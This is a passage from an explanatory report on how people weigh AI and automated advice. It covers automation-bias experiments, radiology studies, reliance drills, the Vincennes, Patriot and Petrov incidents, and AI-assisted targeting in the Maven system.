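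During practice, the cadets got 77 percent right and the public got 52 percent, about what guessing would give. The estimates below include a rough correction, which assumes that first answers in the easier rounds were as accurate as those in practice and that the advice was right in half of the rounds.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with an AI adviser | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed to follow wrong advice | 20 | 143 |
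| Did not change after right advice | 229 | 718 |
| Of these, already had the right answer (estimate) | 200 | 415 |
| Right answers given up for wrong advice (estimate) | 20 of 200, or 10% | 143 of 415, or 34% |
| Wrong answers kept against right advice (estimate) | 30 of 60, or 50% | 305 of 380, or 80% |

By these estimates, the cadets were better at both rejecting wrong advice and accepting right advice. The public may have done better in the easier rounds than in practice. If 65 percent of their first answers were right, the last two figures in their column would be about 28 and 72 percent, still worse than the cadets'. The cadets' estimates are based on only about 60 conflicts in which the AI was right, so the size of the difference is very uncertain.

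It is also unclear what made the cadets different. They knew more about AI, but they were still better at rejecting wrong advice after the researchers controlled for AI background, trust in AI, practice scores, age and sex. None of those factors predicted who would follow wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training might explain the difference, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were also all at one American institution and took part in 2025, three years after the public. They were volunteers, 45 percent of those invited, and received a small amount of course credit.

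The experiment could not measure errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the aid raised no alert. An analyst can make this error when the aid draws no boxes on a frame. The experiment also could not separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's own first answer. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, as a case of algorithm aversion, but a crew can also discount a correct display without any general distrust of machines.

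### Experience with AI

The public's answers came from a larger survey experiment with the same aircraft task. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. They expected people who knew nothing about AI to distrust it, people who knew a little to trust it too much, and people who knew a lot to fall in between.

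One index combined knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated chance of a person changing their answer rose from 20 percent at the bottom of the index to 25 percent in the middle, then fell to 16 percent at the top. Familiarity alone showed a similar pattern, with the chance rising from 19 to 29 percent and then falling to 22 percent.

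The curve measures how often people changed their answers, which is not the same as automation bias. Correcting a mistake on good advice counts the same as abandoning a right answer on bad advice. Horowitz and Kahn also looked at people who had done badly during practice, counting only the changes that corrected a mistake or introduced one. The share that were corrections rose from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as AI background increased, so people with more background seem to have been better at choosing when to take the advice.

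The top of the curve is less certain than the rest because three quarters of the answers came from people who scored below about 0.31 on an index that ran to 0.86. Only 25 of the 9,016 respondents got both knowledge questions fully right. Background also explained very little of the variation in who changed an answer.

Confidence in one's own ability had a clearer effect. When an AI advised them, people who had got every practice round wrong changed their answers more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for people with perfect practice scores. People also changed their answers more often in harder rounds. Both responses make sense, because a person who is likely to be wrong has more to gain from advice. But operators will probably then rely on an aid most when the image is poor, and the aid may also have difficulty with poor images.

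### When the aid is badly wrong

The scripted aircraft advice was either right or wrong. Engineers at Ohio State University tested how the size of an AI's error affects people, using a task closer to the participants' own work. According to Ohio State News, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses monitored patients remotely in a simulation. Each reviewed ten cases and rated their concern about each patient from 0 to 10. Participants performed well if they gave high ratings to patients who were heading for an emergency and low ratings to the others.

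Every case showed the patient's details, vital signs and laboratory results. Some cases included no other help. In others, the AI added a percentage prediction of an emergency, annotations marking relevant data, or both.

More accurate predictions improved performance by 50 to 60 percent, while the most inaccurate ones reduced it by more than 100 percent. A fall that large presumably means participants became more worried about the stable patients than about those in danger.

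The annotations did almost nothing to stop participants from following a prediction that the marked data did not support, even though both were on the same screen. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, which Mike Rayo, one of the researchers, said "swept everything else away". The participants had relevant training, but most were undergraduates, and experienced nurses might have used the data more.

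*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, published in AI Frontiers, argues that an average can hide this kind of failure. If right predictions raised performance by 55 percent and wrong ones lowered it by 100 percent, an aid that was right in nine cases out of ten would raise the average by about 40 percent. A buyer who saw only that average would not know that people did worse with the aid than they would have done alone when it was wrong. The article therefore recommends testing people with good, mediocre and poor predictions and reporting the results separately.

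### Which mistakes people forgive

Operators also form an opinion of an aid from the mistakes they notice. Müller (2025) studied this in three experiments, reported in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*. Participants saw sequences of images taken from the front of a train, with red highlights on the people an AI had supposedly detected. They rated how well the AI had performed and explained their ratings. Müller had made the highlights by hand, which let her choose the mistakes.

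In the first experiment, 33 people each rated 48 sequences of ten images. Some misses were easy for a human to understand because the missed person was small, partly hidden, in an unusual posture or hard to tell from the background. Others were harder to understand because the person was in plain sight. The type of miss affected the ratings, as did the number of images with a mistake and the number of people in the scene.

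Where people stood in relation to the tracks had the strongest influence on how participants judged the AI. An instruction video had told participants that the AI's only task was to detect people and that it could not judge danger, but they apparently still judged it partly on danger. That is a reasonable way to judge a train's safety, but not a detector that has no information about which people matter. An analyst might similarly lose trust in a vehicle detector that misses one missile launcher, even if it finds trucks and launchers equally well.

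Müller cites earlier work in which people used their own perception to guess what a machine could detect, and distrusted detectors that failed on images they found easy. But an analyst can easily correct misses on easy images, and would often have made the same misses as the machine on hard ones. People may therefore trust an aid more when its errors resemble their own, even though such an aid may catch fewer of their mistakes.

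False alarms can also make misses more harmful. In an earlier fault-detection task that Müller describes, an AI sometimes missed the fault and highlighted a harmless area at the same time. This hurt people's performance more than the separate effects of the two mistakes added together, perhaps because the highlight drew attention away from the fault. A yellow box around the wrong vehicle could have the same effect on an analyst, although Müller's own participants were auditing an AI rather than relying on it to find anything.

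### How radiologists combine two opinions

Operators can also give advice some weight without fully accepting or rejecting it. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues varied whether professional radiologists received an AI's predictions and whether they received contextual information that the AI did not have. The contextual information improved the radiologists' performance, but on average the AI's predictions did not. The researchers attribute the lack of improvement from the predictions to radiologists giving them too little weight and wrongly treating them as independent of their own readings.

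The second error matters because a radiologist and an AI examining the same scan may both respond to the same shadow. Ralston warned against making the same mistake when combining reports about an aircraft.

An invented example shows how the two errors interact. A radiologist starts with even odds that a patient has a disease, and the radiologist's own reading raises the odds to 4 to 1. The AI's prediction has a likelihood ratio of 4 on its own, but if the AI is responding mostly to the same shadow the radiologist saw, its prediction may justify multiplying the odds by only 1.5. A radiologist who assumes the two readings are independent and gives the AI half its proper weight will multiply the odds by the square root of 4, or 2, instead of 1.5.

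| How the two readings are combined | Odds | Probability of disease |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly, if they are independent | 4 × 4 = 16 to 1 | 94% |
| Correctly, if they overlap heavily | 4 × 1.5 = 6 to 1 | 86% |
| By the radiologist, in both cases | 4 × 2 = 8 to 1 | 89% |

The same habit makes the radiologist too cautious in the first case and too confident in the second, so telling radiologists to trust the AI more would reduce the first error but worsen the second. When the two readings conflict, underweighting the AI's prediction favours the radiologist's own reading. If the AI's prediction were independent and pointed the other way with a ratio of one quarter, the odds should return to even, but this radiologist would stay at 2 to 1.

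The finding has held up fairly well. Agarwal and colleagues report the same two errors in a version from August 2026. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) describes a separate experiment on how people revise their beliefs after AI recommendations. People in that experiment also underweighted the recommendations, a pattern called automation neglect.

This seems to contradict the nursing experiment, in which people made serious errors by following the AI. However, the studies used very different displays, and their participants had very different levels of experience. The aircraft survey suggests that people who are confident in their own skill are less willing to change an answer, which could explain why professional radiologists were less willing than students to change theirs. No experiment here varied experience and display separately, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

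### Two years in a hospital system

Experiments last minutes or hours, but operators may use an aid for years. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) covered more than 100,000 scans and followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung.

Radiologists agreed with the AI 97 percent of the time when it found no embolism and 84 percent of the time when it flagged one. They rejected 30 percent of its positive findings at first, but only 12 percent by the second year. Some radiologists rejected half of the flags, while others accepted nearly all of them.

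The fall from 30 to 12 percent has at least two possible explanations. The radiologists may have learned when the AI was right, or they may have stopped checking as carefully. Agreement rates cannot distinguish between these. Each radiologist went on to read nearly twice as many scans per month, which might have left less time for checking, but the time per diagnosis stayed stable and patient mortality did not change. These two findings are mildly reassuring, though mortality is a crude measure of whether individual readings were right.

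A military unit that introduced a detector could see the same decline in disagreement. To interpret it, the unit would need ground truth for a sample of the images on which the analyst and the detector disagreed, and for some on which they agreed.

### Reading first

The simplest remedy is to have analysts record their own interpretation before they see the aid's label, which also creates a record of every divergence. A limited search found no trial that compared this order with showing the label first. It does not eliminate automation bias, because in the aircraft experiments all participants answered before the advice arrived, and some still gave up right answers that they could have checked.

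Reading first might also lead people to defend the answer they have committed to, which would turn some automation bias into algorithm aversion. It also takes time, and an analyst can do it only for frames selected without the detector's boxes. A unit could have analysts read a random sample of images first, which would at least show how often they and the aid differ when neither has influenced the other.

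### Showing evidence before the label

A second proposal is to give people organised information instead of a recommendation. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a paper on medical emergencies, describes this as a shift towards helping staff test their own hypotheses. An air-defence display of this kind might show that an aircraft is climbing, is inside an airway and has not answered an interrogation, and leave the officer to decide what that means.

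In the Ohio State experiment, when annotations and a prediction appeared together, the prediction had the stronger influence. Adding evidence to a screen that already shows "hostile" in red may therefore change very little. The experiment does not show what would happen if people studied the evidence and committed to an interpretation before seeing the prediction. Even then, the choice of evidence could steer them toward "hostile" if, for example, the program highlighted only the missing reply to an interrogation.

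### Training

The comparison between cadets and the public suggests that training may help, but it doesn't test whether it does. Testing this would require randomly assigning similar people to receive the training or not, then measuring how they respond to both right and wrong advice. It is also hard to say what the training should teach, because the researchers found no link between AI background and following wrong advice once they had allowed for being a cadet. Practice at identifying aircraft might help more than lessons about algorithms.

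Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found the most effective designs make people think critically about an AI's output and check it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. The Ohio State researchers also conclude that a brief introduction to the technology is not enough for safety-critical work.

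Training also has to prepare people for conditions in which the aid is unreliable, because an operator who has only practised with an accurate aid has had little chance to learn what its failures look like. The National Academies point out that a system trained in one region may perform poorly when searching for targets in another. In 2022 they found that the US Defense Department had no system for regularly checking for this kind of drift, or for telling operators how well an AI suited the problem they were working on. They called for methods of testing people and AI together at and beyond the limits of the AI's competence.

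### Drills with planted errors

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes that organisations secretly insert mistakes into an AI's advice to see whether users notice them and reject the advice. The drills are modelled on the fake scam emails that companies send to their own staff. Users who fail would first get a warning, then a course if the problem continued.

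The proposal defines over-reliance as following AI advice on a problem the user would have solved better alone. An investigator therefore has to know how the user would have done without the advice, which an answer recorded beforehand would show. Without that answer, a failed drill could mean either that the analyst deferred to the aid or that the image was too hard anyway.

A surprise drill during real work gives the most realistic result, but a planted error could cause harm before anyone corrects it. Hunter and colleagues say drills for nuclear command and control should happen only in a separate training environment. The same caution seems to apply to any live targeting system. Hunter and colleagues also warn that drills may make people anxious or teach them to rely on AI too little.

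That last risk comes from the scoring, because a user who rejects every piece of advice passes every drill. A fairer test would mix planted errors with correct advice on images that the user is likely to misread, and count both wrong advice accepted and correct advice rejected. The planted errors should also resemble the aid's real ones, because an analyst who learns to catch crude substitutions may still miss a plausible error, such as confusing two types of truck. The paper is a proposal with no trial results, so whether drills reduce over-reliance remains to be tested.

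### Giving each case to one reader

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to combine the AI's predictions with their own judgment correctly, it is best to assign each case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with AI assistance. Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers on the radiology experiment, and Eric Topol also argue for separate roles in an editorial described in a Radiological Society of North America press release (RSNA, 2025).

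Under the confidence rule that Liu and colleagues tested on photographs, people also never had to weigh the model's answer. A military version could send an analyst only the frames on which the detector's confidence was low, without showing its label. The analyst would have no advice to follow or resist, but nobody would catch the mistakes the detector made with high confidence.

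## Accident investigations in air defence and missile warning

Accident investigators have to work out the right answer from recordings, wreckage and memory, whereas researchers in the experiments on advice knew it before anyone saw the input. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes mistook a climbing airliner for a descending fighter, although the ship's computers recorded the climb. In 2003, a Patriot missile battery's computer classified a British aircraft as an enemy missile, and the crew accepted the classification. In 1983, a Soviet officer correctly rejected a satellite warning of an American attack. Each case belongs in a different cell of the table of who is right, though the Vincennes case fits only roughly.

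### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the Vincennes, a US cruiser fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, shot down Iran Air 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai. The aircraft had been in the air for about seven minutes. All 290 people on board died. The ship's Aegis combat system, which links its radar, computers and weapons, recorded the flight on magnetic tape. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compares the tapes with what the crew reported and remembered.

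The table shows the recording alongside a message the ship sent about ten hours later. A transponder is a radio that replies to an interrogation signal with a code.

| | Ship's message | Aegis recording, from missile launch to impact |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 7,800 feet, descending | 12,950 to 13,500 feet, climbing |
| Speed | 445 knots | About 385 knots |
| Course | 185 degrees | About 210 degrees |
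| Transponder code, military mode (Mode II) | 1100 | None |
| Transponder code, mode shared with civil aircraft (Mode III) | 6675 | 6760 |

The first public account resembled the crew's version. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the aircraft was diving at more than 500 miles per hour outside its normal corridor. It was in fact climbing inside the corridor at about 440 miles per hour.

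The crew's memories of what they saw before they fired are unreliable. One man recalled an altitude of 7,800 feet, which investigators traced to the wreckage falling through that altitude 33 seconds after the first missile struck. But several people remembered hearing before the launch that the aircraft was descending. The main source of those reports was the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who passed track data to the rest of the room. His own console would have shown a steady climb. Three others supported him, though Crowe doubted that they had all independently concluded that the aircraft was descending. The internal circuit the coordinator used is not on the list of circuits the ship recorded, so the timing of his reports depends on testimony.

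Meanwhile, the ship's radio warnings correctly gave the aircraft's altitude as 4,000 feet, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000. Several also addressed it as an Iranian fighter. The people who sent these warnings had combined the machine's measurements with the crew's identification, and they did not see a climbing fighter as a reason to doubt either.

### What Aegis had identified

According to the US Department of Defense report, Aegis measured the airliner's position, speed and altitude and received its transponder code, but did not work out what type of aircraft it was. Crowe wrote that nobody had ever advertised the system as able to do so. The report therefore does not support the common story that Aegis identified a civilian airliner and the crew overruled it. Aegis did automatically label some tracks "assumed enemy", but only objects flying above 55,000 feet at 1,150 knots or more.

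An operator first labelled the track "unknown assumed enemy", as standing orders required for every track that began in Iran. About three minutes later, another operator tagged it "F-14" on the large screen in front of the captain, because colleagues had announced that it was one. The machine's display then showed the crew's own conclusion. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, wrote that entering the aircraft into the system as an F-14 had created an authoritative identification. He also ordered a correction to the rule about tracks from Iran.

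Journalists at first suspected the opposite error, that Aegis had mistaken an airliner for a fighter. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* describes the Navy's fear that the public would blame the system for this, although Aegis had not identified the aircraft as either.

The recorded data were consistent with an airliner but did not prove that the aircraft was one. Any aircraft can transmit in Mode III, and Iranian military aircraft sometimes followed commercial routes. Still, investigators concluded that the captain, Will Rogers, might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in Aegis. The crew misinterpreted accurate measurements, but they did not reject a machine identification, because Aegis had not labelled the aircraft an airliner.

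### Where "F-14" came from

The military transponder code probably came from another aircraft. When the airliner took off, the identification supervisor selected its track and left it selected for almost 90 seconds. Selecting the track set the area from which a separate display accepted transponder replies. That area stayed over Bandar Abbas, an airport that airliners shared with the Iranian air force, while the airliner's symbol moved towards the ship. Atmospheric conditions carried radio signals unusually far, so a reply from a military aircraft on the ground could have reached the ship.

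The supervisor saw code 1100, which the ship's intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s, and told the others in the room. The main Aegis system matched transponder replies to individual tracks, and it held only code 6760 for this one. The two displays supported different identifications, and the supervisor believed the one that was easier to misread. The accident is therefore a poor example of algorithm aversion, because the mistaken identification began when someone trusted a machine's reading.

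Many of the crew also thought they had heard staff in the ship's signals-intelligence room report an F-14. The staff denied making the report, and the investigators could not determine whether they had made it. One officer jumped up and told Captain Rogers that the aircraft was possibly commercial. Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge this, and the engagement continued. The supervisor had checked an airline timetable when the aircraft appeared, but the flight had left 27 minutes late.

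The crew had strong reasons to expect an attack. Iranian fighters had flown during a battle with US ships in April, F-14s had recently moved to Bandar Abbas, and the crew had intelligence warnings of trouble over the Fourth of July weekend. A year earlier, an Iraqi aircraft had hit another US ship, the USS Stark, by mistake. But ten civilian flights were due to leave Bandar Abbas that day, while F-14s had been flying one patrol a day. Based on the number of departures alone, before the gun battle an aircraft leaving Bandar Abbas was more likely to be an airliner than an F-14.

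In the month before the accident, US ships in the area issued 150 challenges, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to commercial ones. Crews challenged aircraft that already looked suspicious, so these figures overstate how common military aircraft were in the overall traffic. Someone who based their prior on memorable challenges would have thought an airliner much less likely than someone who counted flights would.

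Navy medical specialists suggested that stress and expectation had led the information coordinator to distort the data unconsciously, an effect they called "scenario fulfillment". Once he was sure that an F-14 was attacking, he may have misread rising altitudes as falling. The US Department of Defense also offers a simpler explanation, that he may have confused range with altitude or that listeners may have mistaken his falling range figures for altitudes. Investigators never settled on one explanation.

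### The reused track number

Rogers had a different explanation. *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992), a US Naval Postgraduate School thesis, draws on interviews with him and compares his account with the recorded data.

The Vincennes first gave the airliner the track number 4474. The USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles away, reported the same aircraft over the ships' data network as 4131. Aegis matched the two tracks as one aircraft, adopted 4131 and released 4474 without alerting the operators. About three minutes later, a British ship reported a US Navy attack aircraft more than 100 miles away over the network as 4474. In Rogers's account, he asked what 4474 was doing, and an operator typed in the old number and read out the details of the distant aircraft, which was descending.

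The tapes partly support this, showing that someone at one console called up track 4474 for five seconds about two minutes before the missiles left the ship. The distant aircraft was then at 11,900 feet and flying at 448 knots, very close to the 445 knots in the ship's later message and well above the airliner's speed. But a single altitude reading cannot show a descent. The timing fits the accounts of the crew members who remembered a descent beginning 20 to 25 miles from the ship, but not the investigators' finding that the captain received correct altitudes until the aircraft was about 15 miles away.

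The official report found that no two aircraft had the same track number on the network during the period it examined, and concluded that no track crossover had occurred. This does not rule out Rogers's explanation, which requires only that someone typed a number that no longer referred to the airliner. The tapes do not show what the captain and his air-warfare adviser did at their displays, so nobody can check which tracks they called up. The reused number is a plausible source of some of the false reports, but the evidence does not show that it caused all of them.

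### Who looked at the data

The adviser, one of the most experienced officers in the room, did not check the readout in front of him, which showed the aircraft climbing. He told investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. Rogers was watching the gunboats and relied on him in turn. The large screens, which both men used, could not show altitude in real time, and Crowe later recommended adding at least an indication of whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

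The captain of the Sides received much of the same information, including the report of an F-14, and decided that the aircraft was not a threat. He considered how close it would pass to his ship, how poorly suited an F-14 was to attacking ships, the lack of radar emissions and past experience. Two of his crew thought it was a commercial flight and remembered telling the ship's tactical action officer, who did not remember being told. The aircraft was not flying towards the Sides, so he was also in less danger if he wrongly dismissed it. Even so, the difference between the two ships' judgements shows that people can disagree about the same track as sharply as a person and a machine can.

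The senior officers who reviewed the report differed on how much the false descent mattered. Crist thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Crowe thought it unlikely to have determined the decision to fire, because the aircraft was still approaching, had not answered the warnings and would have remained "assumed hostile" even without the F-14 label. The investigators had only one outcome and, unlike experimenters, could not repeat the event with the correct altitude to see what Rogers would have done.

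### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries protected troops from missiles. Early on 23 March 2003, local time, one battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator.

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the inquiry, reports that Patriot's computer classified objects by their flight profile and other characteristics, including whether they answered an interrogation from the identification system. The category for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals, was very broad because it covered many types from around the world. The Tornado's profile fell within this category as the aircraft began its descent.

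The crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They interrogated the object and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

The missing reply was weak evidence, although it seemed to confirm the symbol. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a loss of power that gave the aircrew no warning. The battery could interrogate aircraft in an encrypted mode, but had not loaded the codes for a simpler mode that all coalition aircraft used. The computer had also taken the missing reply into account when it classified the object, so a crew member who treated the symbol and the missing reply as separate signs of a missile would have counted the same fact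 twice.

The crew reached the same wrong answer as the machine, but they had hardly any means of reaching one independently. Their communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so they depended on a radio relay through a nearby battery and lacked the wider picture of air traffic. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and it had covered generic threats rather than false alarms. Automation bias does not describe this well, because they had so little contrary evidence.

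Caplin (2004), then a junior defence minister, told Parliament that the battery had misidentified the Tornado while following its rules of engagement, and that no single cause was to blame. "The battery" covers both the crew and the computer. The inquiry's list of contributory factors is more useful because it separates the classification criteria from the firing rules, the training and the faulty transponder. Tighter criteria would have changed how the machine classified the aircraft, whereas stricter firing rules could have prevented the shot even if the crew and the machine had both still classified it as a missile.

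On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The fullest public accounts come from defence analysts, so the details are less certain than for the Tornado's loss. In these accounts, the system displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist, possibly because several Patriot radars close together were interfering with one another. Crews had kept their launchers on standby as a precaution since the loss of the Tornado. A headquarters officer ordered the battery to make its launchers ready, apparently without meaning it to fire, but the system was in automatic mode and fired once the launchers were ready. There was no missile in the area when the interceptors arrived, and they homed in on the F/A-18.

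If these accounts are right, the Tornado accident began when the computer put a real aircraft in the wrong category, and the F/A-18 accident began when it tracked an object that did not exist. A narrower definition of an anti-radiation missile might have saved the Tornado but would not have saved the F/A-18.

The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance and published a summary in 2005. The board found that the identification system had worked very poorly, a problem seen in earlier exercises, and that the various air-defence systems did not share a reliable picture of air traffic. Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic, and its crews had learned to trust the software. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, along with new software, displays and training.

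The board also pointed out that the procedures suited a heavy missile attack, whereas in this war coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and Patriot engaged only nine ballistic missiles. The two wrongful shootdowns were about one for every 20,000 sorties, but 18 percent of the system's 11 engagements. The share of engagements is much higher because nearly everything in the sky was an aircraft.

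### The Soviet alarm of 1983

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a command centre near Moscow that received data from Oko, the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellite system. The system signalled the launch of an American intercontinental missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm, and no missiles arrived.

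The satellites carried infrared sensors to detect the hot exhaust of a rising missile. They observed the American missile fields at a shallow angle, so that a missile would soon appear against the dark background of space. The usual explanation for the alarm is that a rare alignment of the sun, a satellite and high clouds led the system to classify reflected sunlight as exhaust. The Soviet government kept the incident secret and published no inquiry, so this explanation is less well supported than the findings about the Vincennes or the Tornado. A retired Soviet general, Yury Votintsev, made the false alarm public in the 1990s.

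Petrov's reasons for doubting the alarm are known almost entirely from interviews he gave years later. He said a real American attack would have involved far more than five missiles. He knew that Oko was new and did not fully trust it, and he found it suspicious that the alarm had passed so many automatic checks so quickly. The operators who studied the satellite images told him they could see no missile. Ground radars had not detected one either, although at first any missiles would still have been below their horizon. He also said he had been far from certain, and put the chances that the alarm was real at about even.

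Petrov's argument about numbers shows how a person can use evidence that a classifier leaves out. Oko could assess whether each flash looked like a launch, but Petrov considered whether five launches were plausible as the start of a war. If an American first strike would almost certainly have involved hundreds of missiles, a report of only five was weak evidence of one, even if the system assigned high confidence to each detection. However, Petrov had years to organize his reasons before most of these interviews, and no recording shows which of them he had in mind at the time.

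Petrov disagreed with the warning system, but it is less clear how much harm this prevented. His job was to pass on warnings, and he did not control any weapons. In 2006, Russia's mission to the United Nations said that a decision to retaliate would have required confirmation from several systems. The record does not show how likely his superiors would have been to wait for the ground radars if he had reported an attack. They might have been less patient because relations with the United States were very tense and Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner earlier that month.

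### Expectation, categories, display and time

The table leaves out the F/A-18, for which there is less detail about what the crew saw.

| | Vincennes | Tornado | Soviet alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Expectation** | An attack linked to the gun battle | A missile attack on the troops or the battery | A real first strike would be much larger |
| **Categories** | Every track from Iran began as "unknown assumed enemy" | A very broad definition of an anti-radiation missile | A flash with the features of a launch counted as one |
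| **Display** | No altitude on the large screens; a transponder reading from the wrong place | A missile symbol, with little other information | A launch warning with the highest reliability rating |
| **Time** | Under four minutes from the captain's first warning to his decision | About one minute | Minutes to report, by Petrov's account, and longer for radar to confirm |

Strong expectations misled the crew of the Vincennes but helped Petrov, partly because his were specific enough to reveal a false alarm. The crew expected an attack, and nearly anything the aircraft did could fit one, including flying in a commercial corridor. Petrov had a definite idea of what an attack would look like, and the alarm did not match it.

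In both the Vincennes and Patriot cases, operators used categories that people far from the scene had drawn up in advance, and those categories misled them before anyone had weighed the evidence. "Unknown assumed enemy" means that a contact is unidentified and should be treated as hostile, and the second part seems to have carried more weight on the Vincennes. The missile symbol on the Patriot screen did not show that the category was broad enough to include a descending Tornado.

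More time would probably have saved the Tornado, because its changing path would have given the computer better evidence. Extra time helped less on the Vincennes. Rogers had planned to fire at 20 miles but waited until the aircraft was about 10 miles away, more than a minute later. During that time Aegis continued to show the aircraft climbing, but Rogers received increasingly alarming reports from colleagues who were already convinced it was a threat.

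### The limits of accident evidence

Investigations start after an accident, and an operator who corrects a machine's mislabelling of an airliner usually leaves no report. Accident files therefore underrepresent cases in which people corrected machines, relative to cases in which both were wrong. Petrov's case is an exception because the stakes were so high, though it still took years to become public.

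Records of some lesser incidents survive by chance. In June 1988, the USS Halyburton repeatedly challenged a British Airways flight that was landing at Dubai. The flight turned as the ship directed and nearly collided with another civilian aircraft. The US Department of Defense could describe the incident because air-traffic controllers in Dubai had formally protested, which they might not have done if the two aircraft had been a few miles further apart.

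The files also don't show how often crews and machines disagreed. Calculating that rate would require the number of tracks both had interpreted and the number on which they differed. The rate can't be inferred from the accident itself, which could have happened on a ship where the crew and computers disagreed often or rarely. The closest figure in the Vincennes report is the Navy's count of 150 challenges in a month, but a challenge is an action, and the count doesn't show how either the crew or the system had identified each aircraft.

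Investigators also know the outcome, which makes some signals look more obvious than they were. The altitude readout stands out now because we know the aircraft was an airliner. At the time, it was one of dozens of figures on the consoles of a ship that was turning sharply at 30 knots, with books and loose equipment falling from the desks. Air-defence units could collect better evidence by also saving what the machine displayed and what the operators concluded on ordinary days when nobody fired.

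## Image analysis in current military targeting

The US military's Maven Smart System displays machine-generated labels, and people validate them in the same software. The system therefore probably holds part of the record of everyday use that accident investigators lack, but little of that record is public. The available evidence is one comparison of accuracy from 2024, press accounts of an unpublished inquiry into a strike on a school, and a test in which commercial AI models examined images of the same site.

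### From a satellite image to a list of targets

The name Maven refers to both a program and a platform. Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017, includes software that recognises targets automatically. Maven Smart System is the platform where users see that software's detections alongside data from many other sources. According to CSIS, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency took over production of the recognition models in 2022, while Palantir was the main builder of the platform. The platform can also take in detections from outside software, so a wrong label on the screen may come from a model that Palantir did not make.

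Maven's map marks potential targets with yellow boxes and uses blue outlines for friendly forces and places that should not be struck, such as schools and hospitals, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a 2024 summary of reporting by Bloomberg. The blue outlines presumably come from databases, since a school can look much like any other building from above. If so, a school not recorded as one gets no outline. The recognition models also highlight changes, such as a build-up of equipment that may indicate a new base, but the summary does not mention any function for detecting that a base has become something else.

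People who check a program's labels start by reviewing its output. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a 2020 exercise in North Carolina in which soldiers of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps studied satellite images that an AI program had just scanned. The program had picked out a decommissioned tank and prompted the soldiers to confirm it. They did, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. The soldiers could accept or reject the program's choice, but their answer did not show whether they would have chosen the tank on their own.

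The corps went on to develop Maven Smart System with technology companies through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, according to CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition*. An assessment that CSIS cites found that about 20 people using the system could match the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 Iraq war. *The Brain of the Battlefield*, an article from the US military's media service, DVIDS, calls Maven a "digital spotter" that saves analysts hours of watching video.

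Such a spotter is very hard to do without because there is so much imagery. In 2022, an executive of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. At that rate, keeping up with Maxar alone would take about 31,000 analysts.

Language models add another layer of interpretation between the image and the analyst. CSIS describes them as answering analysts' questions and finding patterns over time in thousands of detections made by other models. If a detector has labelled buses as trucks, a language model that works only from its labels may report a build-up of trucks. An official told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models make targeting five times as fast, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision, though neither figure measures accuracy.

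Once an object or site becomes a proposed target, it goes through a second round of review. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), intelligence analysts, targeting specialists, lawyers and commanders have traditionally taken part in this review, and Maven now sits between the first intelligence inputs and the later reviews. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, said humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. But someone who approves a target late in the process may see the description "naval facility" without studying the image behind it.

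Other armed forces work in similar ways. NATO bought a version of Maven in 2025. The same year, Ukraine's deputy defence minister said AI was analysing more than 50,000 video streams from the front every month to identify targets and place them on a map.

### Analysts and Maven's recognition models in 2024

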